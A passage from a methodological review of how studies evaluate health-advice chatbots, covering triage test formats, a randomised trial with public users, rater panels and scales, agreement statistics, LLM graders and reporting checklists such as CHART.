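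The team then ran a closer replication with the original 60 vignettes, six models and four prompts. An LLM rewrote the vignettes in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites and found eight that had changed the urgency or content, which the team replaced. Two LLMs converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Required answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
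|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, free text made the models look worse. In the patient-style version of the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The LLM judges had to score only the main recommendation, so they often recorded this as "within 24–48 hours". When the models had to answer the same message by choosing a letter, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

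Fraile Navarro and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a rate that changes this much with the format is a property of the measurement. As they acknowledge, each prompt produced new answers, so the advice itself may have changed along with the scoring. The format also doesn't explain the asthma case without measurements, which the models usually under-triaged under every prompt. They chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 answers to the original prompt, 2 of 12 letter answers to the patient-style prompt, and none of the 12 free-text answers.

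The disagreement about the asthma case is largely medical. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider the case an emergency because raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and reduced airflow point to impending respiratory failure. They also labelled the version without these measurements an emergency. The physician who audited the replication did not agree that the patient clearly needed the emergency department. If that physician is right, most of the 33 errors were defensible advice.

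The replication's 16.7% is also not directly comparable with the original 51.6%, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On the same four emergency prompts, ChatGPT Health had made one error (25%). Across all 60 vignettes in that variant, it gave an acceptable answer 80.0% of the time, close to the other models' 81.8%. The replication team could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, so its free-text advice on these cases remains unknown.

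Other tests suggest that under-triage is not limited to one product. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. A few answers contained no explicit triage recommendation, which would not show up if the chatbots had to answer with a letter.

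To find where the format has its effect, a follow-up study by Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, measured the internal activity of three small open-weight models as they processed the 60 vignettes. The researchers could tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly from the activity on the case description, whichever format the prompt required. The difference was harder to detect just before the model chose a letter. This suggests that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer, though the evidence is correlational.

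The direction of the effect also varied between the three models. Free text raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B but lowered it by 10.0 points for the larger Gemma 3 12B and by 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B, though the Qwen3-8B drop could be chance. Researchers therefore can't correct a multiple-choice score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### What happens when the public writes the messages

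In all these triage tests, researchers decided what the model was told, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) let members of the public decide. The Oxford team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

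Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being in each situation. They chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the correct action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

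They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one during chats with participants | Chose the correct action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models did much worse than the models did alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the correct action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the correct action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

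Bean and colleagues attribute this to failures in the interaction. The table shows the first loss. The models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they received the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations, 16 of which began with incomplete information. The user added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also misread some messages, for instance by focusing on a minor detail.

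The second loss came after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad ones.

In one case, two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The difference in wording may have caused the different advice, but random variation could also explain it, and one reply per user is not enough to tell which.

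The comparison with the control group is strong evidence because the researchers assigned participants at random and gave every group the same scenarios. But the participants were not ill, and a person in pain might describe symptoms differently or take the advice more seriously. The three models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The study shows that a model's score alone can be a poor predictor of how well its users do, but the gap between the two may have changed since then.

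### Standardised prompts and natural messages

Standardised prompts let researchers identify what caused an answer to change. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same text for each vignette and changed only selected details. When they added a remark such as a friend's reassurance to borderline cases, the share of answers with a different triage level rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. If patients had written all the messages in their own words, the remark's effect would have been harder to separate from differences in style.

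Using a single standardised prompt is less useful for ranking chatbots. In the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the most accurate model changed with every prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 led with the original template, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the original wording and free text, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with patient-style wording and a letter. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash tied for first with patient-style wording and free text. The gaps were mostly a few percentage points on 60 vignettes, so chance probably explains some of the changes. But a team that had used only one of these prompts would not have seen the leader change.

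Natural messages are a better guide to the answers patients receive, but people leave out different details, so researchers need many messages to compare two chatbots. Even research on prompts rarely includes natural messages. Of the 12 studies that Incze and colleagues reviewed, three involved real users and one measured clinical outcomes.

Researchers have tried to save effort by having an LLM play the patient. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way, the simulated users did better than the human participants. The simulated results also varied less and were only weakly correlated with the human results. A chatbot that does well with simulated patients may therefore still fail with real ones.

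Rewriting a vignette in a patient's voice takes even less work, but it produces only the first message of a conversation. In the replication, about 60% of the free-text answers to these rewrites made the advice depend on missing information, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the models never received a reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model can ask questions and learn the same facts. This would allow a fair comparison of how well models ask for information, but it would not include patients who misunderstand the question or forget to mention the most important symptom.

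## How answers are scored: raters, scales and reference standards

In a careful study, a researcher removes the chatbot's name from each answer, shuffles the answers and sends them to several raters. The raters score each answer against a reference standard on one or more scales, and the researchers combine the scores. Few teams report doing all of this, and without those details a reader can't tell what a score of 4 out of 5 means.

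### What counts as a correct answer

Huo and colleagues found that in 89 of 137 studies (65.0%), the investigators judged the answers by their own opinion, without citing a source. Another 21 (15.3%) used clinical guidelines as the reference standard. A few used a textbook, a research article or an online reference work such as UpToDate, and 14 (10.2%) did not report their standard.

Experts are often right without looking anything up, but readers can't check their judgement, and two experts may expect different things of the same answer. Omissions are a particular problem because chatbots write fluently, and a rater who hasn't decided beforehand what a good answer must contain can easily overlook a missing warning. Raters can check answers against a written standard, like the table the Suzhou team drew up before querying the chatbots.

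Guidelines don't settle every question, because they go out of date and differ on some points, such as the thresholds for vitamin D deficiency. Huo and colleagues classed only four of the guideline-based standards as fully evidence-based. Physicians can also disagree about a single case, as they did over the asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health dispute. A team that finds such a disagreement should report it, because readers learn little about the chatbot when raters mark one of two defensible answers wrong.

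### Who the raters are and what they know

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies published up to July 2025 in which people rated an LLM's answers. Its tables show that 47 of the rating panels had five or fewer members, and 22 of those had only one or two. In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty.

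Specialists know the subject best, but they also share the habits of their field. If three hip surgeons all overlook a reason to avoid an operation, their agreement will make the score look more trustworthy than it is. Clinicians are also an odd choice to judge whether patients would understand an answer or find it empathetic, as they did in some studies that Yang and colleagues point to. Only nine of the 71 panels combined clinicians with other people, such as patients or students.

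Teams don't seem to recruit more raters when the stakes are higher. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies and found that those on clinical decision support had the lowest median number of raters, despite the high risk. They suggest that qualified raters for this work are harder to find and more expensive.

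Raters also need to know how to use the scale. Only 18 (13.1%) of the studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed described training the raters or standardising the procedure. Without training, one rater may deduct a point for a missing warning while another deducts points only for false statements.

Blinding means hiding from the raters which system or person wrote an answer. Huo and colleagues found it in 16 studies (11.7%). Tam and colleagues found it in 41 of their 142 (29%), while 20 were openly unblinded and 80 included no information on blinding. Blinding matters because raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer can affect their scores. In an experiment reported in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025), online participants rated replies as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was. They gave the highest ratings to chatbot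 replies that the researchers had labelled as a physician's.

Removing the chatbot's name may not blind the raters, because they can recognise a chatbot by its style. Shi and colleagues kept the length and formatting of the answers, since parents would see them too, so they call their study "de-identified and randomized rather than fully blinded". They didn't test whether the raters could tell the chatbots apart. A team can test this with little extra work by asking each rater to guess the source after scoring. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

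The order of the answers can also affect the scores, because a mediocre answer looks better after a bad one and raters get tired. Huo and colleagues list no study that randomised the order, although at least one in their sample did. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), raters saw a physician's reply and a chatbot's reply to each question in random order.

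### What the scales measure

In the review by Yang and colleagues, 24 of 71 studies used a five-point scale, the most common tool. Another 23 used a rubric, or set of scoring rules, that the researchers wrote for that study. Only two relied entirely on validated instruments, which are questionnaires tested before use. Five studies never defined the qualities they rated. Shared terms can also be misleading, since "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others.

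A five-point accuracy scale is quick and flexible, but its points can mean different things to different raters. If an answer gives the right dose but leaves out one warning, one rater may call it "good" and another "fair". Yang and colleagues recommend describing each point and giving raters an example answer for each.

Reviewers who combine studies have to convert different scales to a common one. Ramadanov and colleagues reduced four kinds of scale to "acceptable" or not. They counted an answer as acceptable if it was "good" on a five-point scale, earned a B, or was satisfactory with "minimal clarification". The pooled accuracy of 88.6% therefore includes answers that a surgeon thought needed some clarification. Two of the studies both tested GPT-4o and used a five-point scale, but Ayik and colleagues found all 20 answers accurate, while Gültekin and colleagues found 19 of 30 accurate.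 The studies used different questions and raters, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which caused the gap.

Researchers also borrow instruments from studies of leaflets and websites.

| Instrument | What it was built to judge | Main problem with chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | Written information about treatment choices | Many questions to chatbots aren't about choosing a treatment |
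| Global Quality Score | The overall quality of health websites | One number covers several different qualities |
| PEMAT | Whether patients can understand and act on educational material | It doesn't test whether the advice is correct |
| Readability formulas | How hard a text is to read | They ignore the meaning |

DISCERN, published in 1998, scores a text partly on whether it describes the benefits and risks of each treatment. This criterion suits a leaflet on options for prostate cancer, but only four of the 44 questions in the Suzhou study concerned treatment and follow-up. A good answer about whether a formula-fed baby needs vitamin D may have no treatments to compare. DISCERN also doesn't measure whether a text is accurate, so a well-organised answer with the wrong dose could score well.

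The Global Quality Score is a single rating from 1 to 5, so a low score doesn't show whether the answer was wrong, incomplete or badly organised. The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) is more specific, and its version for printed material covers word choice, organisation and layout, among other things. It can show that parents would know what to do after reading an answer, but not whether the advice is correct.

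Tests on leaflets don't show that an instrument works for chatbots. The Suzhou raters agreed closely on DISCERN scores, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical scores) of 0.89. This means they applied DISCERN consistently, but raters can also be consistent with an instrument that measures the wrong thing. To validate DISCERN for chatbots, researchers would need to show that answers with higher scores are better by some independent measure, such as whether patients make better decisions after reading them.

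Rubrics designed for AI can also have items that don't fit. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) tested a rubric with ten domains, partly on replies to health questions from Reddit. Raters chose "not applicable" for more than 30% of the ratings on references. That option is better than making raters give a low score for something the reply didn't need.

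Readability formulas ignore the meaning of a text, as the one for the Flesch-Kincaid grade shows:

0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

An answer with 15 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word gets a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9.1. Splitting every sentence in half lowers the grade to 6.2, even if the words stay the same and the text becomes choppy. Changing a dose from 400 units to 40,000 hardly affects the grade.

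Which chatbot ranks as easiest to read can also depend on the formula. In the Suzhou study, ChatGPT had the best Flesch-Kincaid grade and Gemini had the best Flesch Reading Ease score. Both formulas use only sentence length and syllables per word, but they weight them differently. Neither measures comprehension, so researchers have to ask parents whether they understand an answer.

### How to measure agreement between raters

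When two raters accept or reject each answer, researchers often report their agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each accepted answers at their usual rate without reading them. As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance.

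Suppose two raters score 30 answers. Each accepts 28, and they both accept the same 26.

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Rater A rejects | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 2 | 30 |

They agree on 26 of 30 answers, so pₒ is 0.867. By chance, they would both accept (28/30)² of the answers and both reject (2/30)², so pₑ is 0.876. Kappa is therefore

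(0.867 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) ≈ −0.07

The raters agreed on 26 of 30 answers (87%), but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was slightly below zero. Two raters who accept nearly every answer will agree on most of them by chance, which leaves little room to do better. If each rater had accepted half of the answers and they had still agreed on 26, kappa would have been 0.73.

The low kappa is informative here, although some researchers dismiss such values as a quirk of the formula. The two raters never rejected the same answer, so if the study is meant to find bad answers, their ratings give no reason to trust either rater's rejections. But they disagreed on only four answers. If they had agreed on one rejection, with each still accepting 28 answers, kappa would have risen to 0.46.

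The best remedy is to print the table of counts. Researchers can also report agreement separately for acceptances and rejections. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared acceptances divided by the two raters' combined total of acceptances, or 52/56 = 93%. The same calculation for rejections gives a negative agreement of 0/4 = 0%, so the raters largely agreed on which answers to accept but never agreed on one to reject.

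Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.85 for the same 30 answers, so a team could report either −0.07 or 0.85 from identical data. AC1 is less sensitive to how rare rejections are, but reporting it alone would hide that the raters never agreed on a rejection.

The Suzhou result looks stronger in this light. Its kappa for safety was 0.84 although only 9% of the answers were unsafe, so the raters must have largely agreed on which ones. Many teams don't report any such statistic. Tam and colleagues counted only five studies that used Cohen's kappa and three that used an intraclass correlation.

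### The QUEST framework

Tam and colleagues used their review to propose QUEST, a procedure for human evaluation. The acronym stands for five groups of qualities to rate: the information in an answer, the model's reasoning and understanding of the question, its style, the possible harm and the user's trust. The groups contain 17 dimensions, from accuracy to empathy, and a team chooses those that suit its task.

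The procedure has three phases. In the first, the team defines the task and what counts as success, chooses the sample and raters, and writes a scoring guide. In the second, the team trains the raters, who then score some answers. If the raters disagree too much, the team revises the guide, retrains them and has them score again until they agree well enough, for example with a kappa of at least 0.7. In the third, the team calculates a mean or median for each dimension and compares the results with automatic measures.

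Training raters on a small batch before they score the rest is sensible and would have exposed many of the problems above. The kappa target of 0.7 is harder to defend because, when nearly all answers are good, raters can miss it over one or two disputed answers, as in the example. Raters who discuss their scores until they agree are also no longer independent, so a team should report their agreement from before the discussion too.

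QUEST recommends at least 130 answers and six raters for clinical uses, and 100 answers and four raters for education. These sample sizes come from the 75th percentile of what earlier studies used, not from a calculation of how precise the results would be. Ruling out rare harm would require far more than 130 answers.

### ChatGPT against physicians on Reddit

The study by Ayers and colleagues is probably the best-known comparison between a chatbot and doctors, and it shows how much a result can depend on scoring. The team randomly selected 195 questions that a physician had answered in October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified credentials answer medical questions. They then entered each question into ChatGPT, which was running GPT-3.5 at the time, in a new session on 22 or 23 December 2022.

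In a study by Ayers and colleagues, three health professionals from a team of five compared each pair of replies. The researchers had shuffled the replies and removed phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". The raters chose the better reply and scored both from 1 to 5 for quality and for empathy, without a reference standard. The researchers argued that such judgements are inherently subjective, so they averaged the raters' scores.

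| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by raters | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |
| Mean length in words | 52 | 211 |

The last row drew an objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, where James Davenport of the University of Bath argued that length and style must have revealed which answers came from the chatbot. Mirella Lapata of the University of Edinburgh added that, without controlling for length, nobody could know whether the raters had judged style or content.

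Ayers and colleagues had already acknowledged in the paper that raters might have mistaken length for empathy, and they repeated the comparison using only the longer physician replies. ChatGPT's lead was much smaller, but raters still preferred it in 71.4% of comparisons when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and in 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter.

Even that check doesn't equalise the lengths. The longest quarter of physician replies includes some of only about 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. A fairer test would ask both for replies of similar length. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, came close to this by taking ten exchanges from real patient records and asking ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human had.

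The setting also favoured the chatbot. The physicians were volunteers replying to strangers in public, and a quarter of their replies had 17 words or fewer. A patient's own doctor would have the medical history and might write more warmly. Ayers and colleagues named the use of the forum as their main limitation. They proposed that chatbots draft messages for clinicians to edit, not that chatbots replace clinicians.

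The scoring itself has problems that get less attention: the raters had co-written the paper, used scales that nobody had validated, and gave no separate score for accuracy. One patient had swallowed a toothpick. The physician wrote that it had probably passed into the intestines, while ChatGPT said that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" it had passed through the digestive system. Davenport considered the physician's statement more accurate, but all three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply. In a head injury case, they gave the physician's reply a higher average quality score but still all chose ChatGPT's as the better one. Raters' preferences therefore can't be used as a measure of medical quality.

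Later studies have largely confirmed the result for forum questions. The 2025 experiment on empathy replicated it in a large sample of online participants. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* also reports that chatbot replies contained more validation, more praise for seeking help and more medical information, so length alone may not explain the ratings. In the OMNI pilot, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received fewer negative ratings than physicians' Reddit replies in every domain except referencing.

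The result reversed when the questions came from health professionals. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared ChatGPT with physicians on complex questions about drug treatment. ChatGPT's information was of markedly lower quality, and its replies contained factual errors three to eight times as often. Correcting such replies could take a doctor longer than writing one. Chatbots probably do write better replies than busy volunteers on a forum, but that is a much narrower finding than "ChatGPT outperforms doctors" and leaves open how chatbots compare with a patient's own physician.

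### When the average hides a dangerous answer

Averaging scores lets good answers offset a dangerous one. Suppose one chatbot scores 5 on 29 answers and 1 on another that could kill a patient, for a mean of 4.87. A second chatbot gives 30 safe but dull answers that each score 4, for a mean of 4.0. Anyone choosing by the average would pick the first chatbot.

Similarly, in the Suzhou study, Doubao had both the highest median Global Quality Score (5 out of 5) and the most unsafe answers (six of 44). Medians hide low scores even more than means do. The median of 44 answers could be 5 even if 20 of them had scored 1, so it helps that Shi and colleagues also give the quartiles and count the unsafe answers separately.

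Most teams don't count harmful answers separately. According to the tables in the review by Yang and colleagues, 12 of 71 studies rated whether an answer could cause harm. The others may have deducted points for dangerous advice under accuracy, but readers can't identify those deductions from an average score.

Combining the raters' votes can also hide a dangerous answer. Under the Suzhou team's majority rule, an answer counts as safe even if two of the five raters consider it unsafe, and those two may be the only ones who noticed a wrong dose. Researchers could report how many answers at least one rater flagged as unsafe, then have another expert examine each of them. Some flags would be false alarms, but the extra work is small for a study with a few hundred answers.

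A count of unsafe answers gives an unnecessary blood test the same weight as a missed emergency. Teams can distinguish them by rating how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality has a scale for the severity of harm, which Tam and colleagues list among the tools that researchers can apply to LLMs. Papers should also include the worst answers in full so that readers can judge them.

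### Letting another LLM grade the answers

Clinicians have little time to grade answers, and this constrains almost every choice described so far. An LLM can grade thousands of answers in the time a panel needs for a few dozen, so researchers increasingly consider using one as a rater. Tam and colleagues called this idea "problematic" in 2024 because LLMs produce misinformation. Models have improved greatly since then, and researchers can test whether one can grade a particular kind of answer.

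Checking whether an answer mentions a particular warning is easier than deciding whether the advice is good. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, has an LLM check answers against criteria that physicians wrote. But simple criteria can still miss important details. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues replicated the ChatGPT Health test, the LLM judges often recorded conditional advice to go to the emergency department as "within 24–48 hours". A human rater with the same instructions might have done the same.

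To check an LLM grader, researchers need clinicians to score some of the same answers independently. Raw agreement is a poor test, as it is for two human raters. In the Suzhou study, a grader that marked every answer safe would have agreed with the panel on 200 of 220 answers (91%) but missed all 20 unsafe ones. Reporting what share of the unsafe answers the grader caught, and how often it flagged safe ones, is more useful. Clinicians' agreement with each other is a reasonable benchmark, since no grader can agree perfectly with doctors who disagree among themselves.

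If these error rates are known, researchers can correct the result. Suppose a grader catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On the 220 Suzhou answers, it would flag 16 of the 20 unsafe answers and 10 of the 200 safe ones, which suggests an unsafe rate of 11.8%. The corrected rate is

(0.118 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 9.1%

which matches the panel's figure. The correction is only as good as the error rates, however. If the 80% came from 20 unsafe answers, its 95% interval would run from 58% to 92%.

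An LLM grader's error rate may also differ between chatbots. The grader might overrate answers that resemble its own, or miss a factual error that it would also make. Clinicians therefore need to check a sample of answers from every chatbot in the comparison, including answers that the grader passed. If they review only the flagged answers, they won't see the dangerous ones that the grader missed.

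## Reporting guidelines and whether they help

Many of the faults in this literature are omissions. Papers leave out the exact model, the prompts, or whether the raters knew which chatbot they were scoring. A reporting guideline lists such details for authors to include, but it can't enforce compliance. A journal can require authors to submit a completed checklist, and its editors can either compare it with the manuscript or leave it unread.

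Reporting guidelines also cover how a study is described in the paper, not how it is carried out. A team that asked a chatbot only 12 questions can satisfy an item on sample size by explaining why it asked 12.

### How researchers developed CHART

Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) introduced the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. They took 120 candidate items from their earlier review of 137 studies and put them through a Delphi process, in which experts separately rate each item, see how the group voted, and then rate again.

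The team invited 1,043 people, including clinicians, journal editors, AI researchers and patients, and 531 completed both rounds of voting. They rated each item on a scale from "include" to "exclude" and suggested new ones, which brought the total to 140. A panel of 48 people, four of them patient partners, then discussed the results in three four-hour online meetings. The panel looked most closely at items on which fewer than 80% of voters had agreed. Finally, people who had written earlier chatbot studies tested the draft on published papers, which led to only minor changes.

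A Delphi process shows what experts consider important, but it doesn't test whether an item makes papers more useful. About half of those invited did not complete both rounds, and the team found some participants through its own panel members, so other experts might have voted differently. Still, the panel cut 140 candidate items to 12, with 39 subitems, which suggests it chose with some care.

### What CHART asks for

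Seven of the 12 items concern a study's methods, and the rest cover the title and abstract, introduction, results, discussion and open science. The table below shows some of the main requirements. The last column gives invented statements, each of which would satisfy at least part of the item while describing a weak study.

| Subject | What the paper must state | A statement that complies |
|---|---|---|
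| Model | Name, version, date of release or last update, and whether it is open or proprietary | "We tested a proprietary model last updated in 2023." |
| Prompts | Full text, sources, how the team developed them and who took part | "One author wrote the prompts and tried no alternatives." |
| Query strategy | Route of access, date, city and country, use of separate chats, and all the answers | "We asked all 30 questions in one chat." |
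| Reference standard | What counts as a correct answer, who judged the answers, and whether they knew which chatbot had written them | "Two authors used their own judgement and knew the chatbot's name." |
| Harm | The results of checking for harmful, biased or misleading answers | "We found no harmful advice in 20 answers." |

CHART also requires a description of how wrong answers differed from the reference standard. This is one of its most useful requirements, because an accuracy of 90% doesn't show whether the other 10% were trivial slips or missed emergencies.

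CHART has no separate item on agreement between raters or on whether the model might have seen the test questions in training. It covers repeated questions only as part of "any evaluation of reproducibility", so a team that asked each question once can comply by saying so. CHART also doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time. Until Huo and colleagues publish extensions for these, they advise authors to combine CHART with the established checklist for their type of study, such as CONSORT for randomised trials.

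### How the other checklists differ

MI-CLEAR-LLM, the checklist that Ko and colleagues used to assess papers in leading journals, is narrower. It had six items in 2024, when most teams used public chatbot websites. Park and colleagues expanded it to eight categories in 2025 because more teams had begun to use APIs or run models on their own computers.

TRIPOD-LLM is much broader, covering nearly any use of an LLM in health care. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) adapted it from a guideline for medical prediction models. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) introduced the newest of the four guidelines in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*. REFINE also covers other foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data), including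 those that interpret scans.

| Guideline | Scope | Who wrote it | Length | Distinctive demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHART | Chatbots that summarise evidence or give health advice | Panel of 48, after a survey of 531 people | 12 items, 39 subitems | Place of the queries, all answers, harmful answers |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Accuracy of LLMs in health care | Seven authors, six of them in radiology departments | 8 categories | Temperature, number of attempts, how the team combined repeated answers, overlap with training data |
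| TRIPOD-LLM | Developing, adapting or testing LLMs in health care | 25 authors, using a shortened Delphi process | 19 items, 50 subitems | Raters' instructions and agreement, age of the test data, computing used |
| REFINE | LLMs and other foundation models in medical research | 57 contributors, 68% of them experts in radiology AI | 44 items | Separate sections on randomness, dataset integrity and implementation |

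TRIPOD-LLM is shorter in practice than it looks, because only 32 of its subitems apply to every study. Whether the others apply depends on the study's design and the model's task, such as answering questions or summarising records.

REFINE grew from 39 items to 44 during its Delphi process. The 54 panelists approved every original item and all nine new proposals, and the team then split and merged some items. The first draft may have been good, but experts who consider items one at a time have little reason to reject any. Each item sounds reasonable, and the work of completing the whole list falls to researchers writing future papers.

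### Whether reporting has improved

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checked 246 radiology studies published between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2024. Three reviewers independently recorded whether each study reported the main elements of MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM. The paper then compared the 124 studies published before TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online on 25 July 2024 with the 122 published on or after that date.

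| What the paper reported | All studies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27.6% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 35.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts per question | 22.8% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Temperature or a similar setting | 16.7% | 13.7% | 19.4% |

The figure for temperature is uncertain because the text of the results gives 13.8% instead of 16.7%. One of the three reviewers had helped write MI-CLEAR-LLM and so had an interest in showing that authors need it. However, recording whether a paper gives a date leaves little room for bias.

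Only the decline in reporting full prompts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More of the later papers printed only examples of their prompts. TRIPOD-LLM is very unlikely to have caused this, so reporting evidently changes for other reasons too.

The comparison was also too early to show much. The "after" period lasted just over five months, and MI-CLEAR-LLM came out only in September 2024. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that authors could not have used guidelines that appeared after they had submitted their papers. Even for reporting of the exact model version, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 13. The review is good evidence that reporting in radiology was poor up to the end of 2024, but it provides almost no evidence about whether guidelines help.

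No published study appears to have measured adherence to CHART or compared chatbot studies from before and after its release in 2025. Huo and colleagues expect reporting to improve because it did after earlier guidelines in other fields. Two recent before-and-after comparisons of other guidelines are less encouraging.

*Reporting of the harms from randomized controlled trials for psoriasis* compared trials from before and after a 2022 guideline on reporting side effects. It found no significant overall improvement, and the share of trials that identified who had assessed the side effects fell by 19 percentage points. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* examined 522 abstracts on AI prediction models in orthopaedic surgery, 308 of them from the 18 months after TRIPOD+AI, the guideline that TRIPOD-LLM extends. None of the 522 met all four criteria. The share that gave the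 numbers of both participants and outcome events rose from 32.7% to 39.9%, though this could be due to chance.

Abstracts are short, and neither comparison shows what would have happened without the guideline. A stronger test of CHART would compare journals that require the checklist with similar journals that don't, using papers published before and after the requirement took effect.

### What a study that follows CHART looks like

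In *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed what they call relevant recommendations from CHART. They tested how well five models answer patients' questions about losing part of their visual field, which can be a sign of a stroke or brain tumour. They put 30 questions in Chinese to each model through an API on 15 August 2026, using a new session for each question.

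Their paper gives each model's exact API identifier, release date and, where the company discloses it, knowledge cutoff. It also states that web search was off, there were no added instructions, the temperature was at its default and each model used its highest reasoning setting. A supplement contains all 30 questions in Chinese and English and defines each point on the scoring scales. Another team could repeat most of the procedure without asking for more information.

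The scoring is just as clear. Three raters scored each answer independently, without knowing which model had written it. When their scores differed by two points or more, they discussed the answer and, if necessary, asked a fourth expert. The team calculated agreement from the scores given before discussion. It also counted low safety scores separately and found that 10 of the 150 answers scored 3 or less out of 5, including three that scored 2 or less.

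Some weaknesses remain, and the team discloses most of them. It asked each question only once, so it can't tell how much the answers vary. None of Kimi K3's 30 answers scored 3 or less for safety, but by the rule of three, this is consistent with a true rate of such answers of up to 10%. The team doesn't explain in the methods section why it chose 30 questions, or describe in the results section what was wrong with the three worst answers, although CHART calls for both.

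Li and colleagues also could not verify which snapshot of each model had answered. They reported the model identifiers on the CHART checklist, but a checklist cannot stop a company from changing the model behind an identifier, so a reader who uses the same one could reach a different version.

Other studies that follow CHART have similar limits. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, which covers irritable bowel syndrome, cites CHART as a way to improve reproducibility but does not test whether repeating a question produces the same answer. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* supplies a completed checklist, but it uses only 20 questions and treats the 100 answers from five models as its units of analysis. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer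 prognostic information* also supplies a checklist, but it scores chatbots on the JAMA benchmarks for websites.

### Objections to the guidelines

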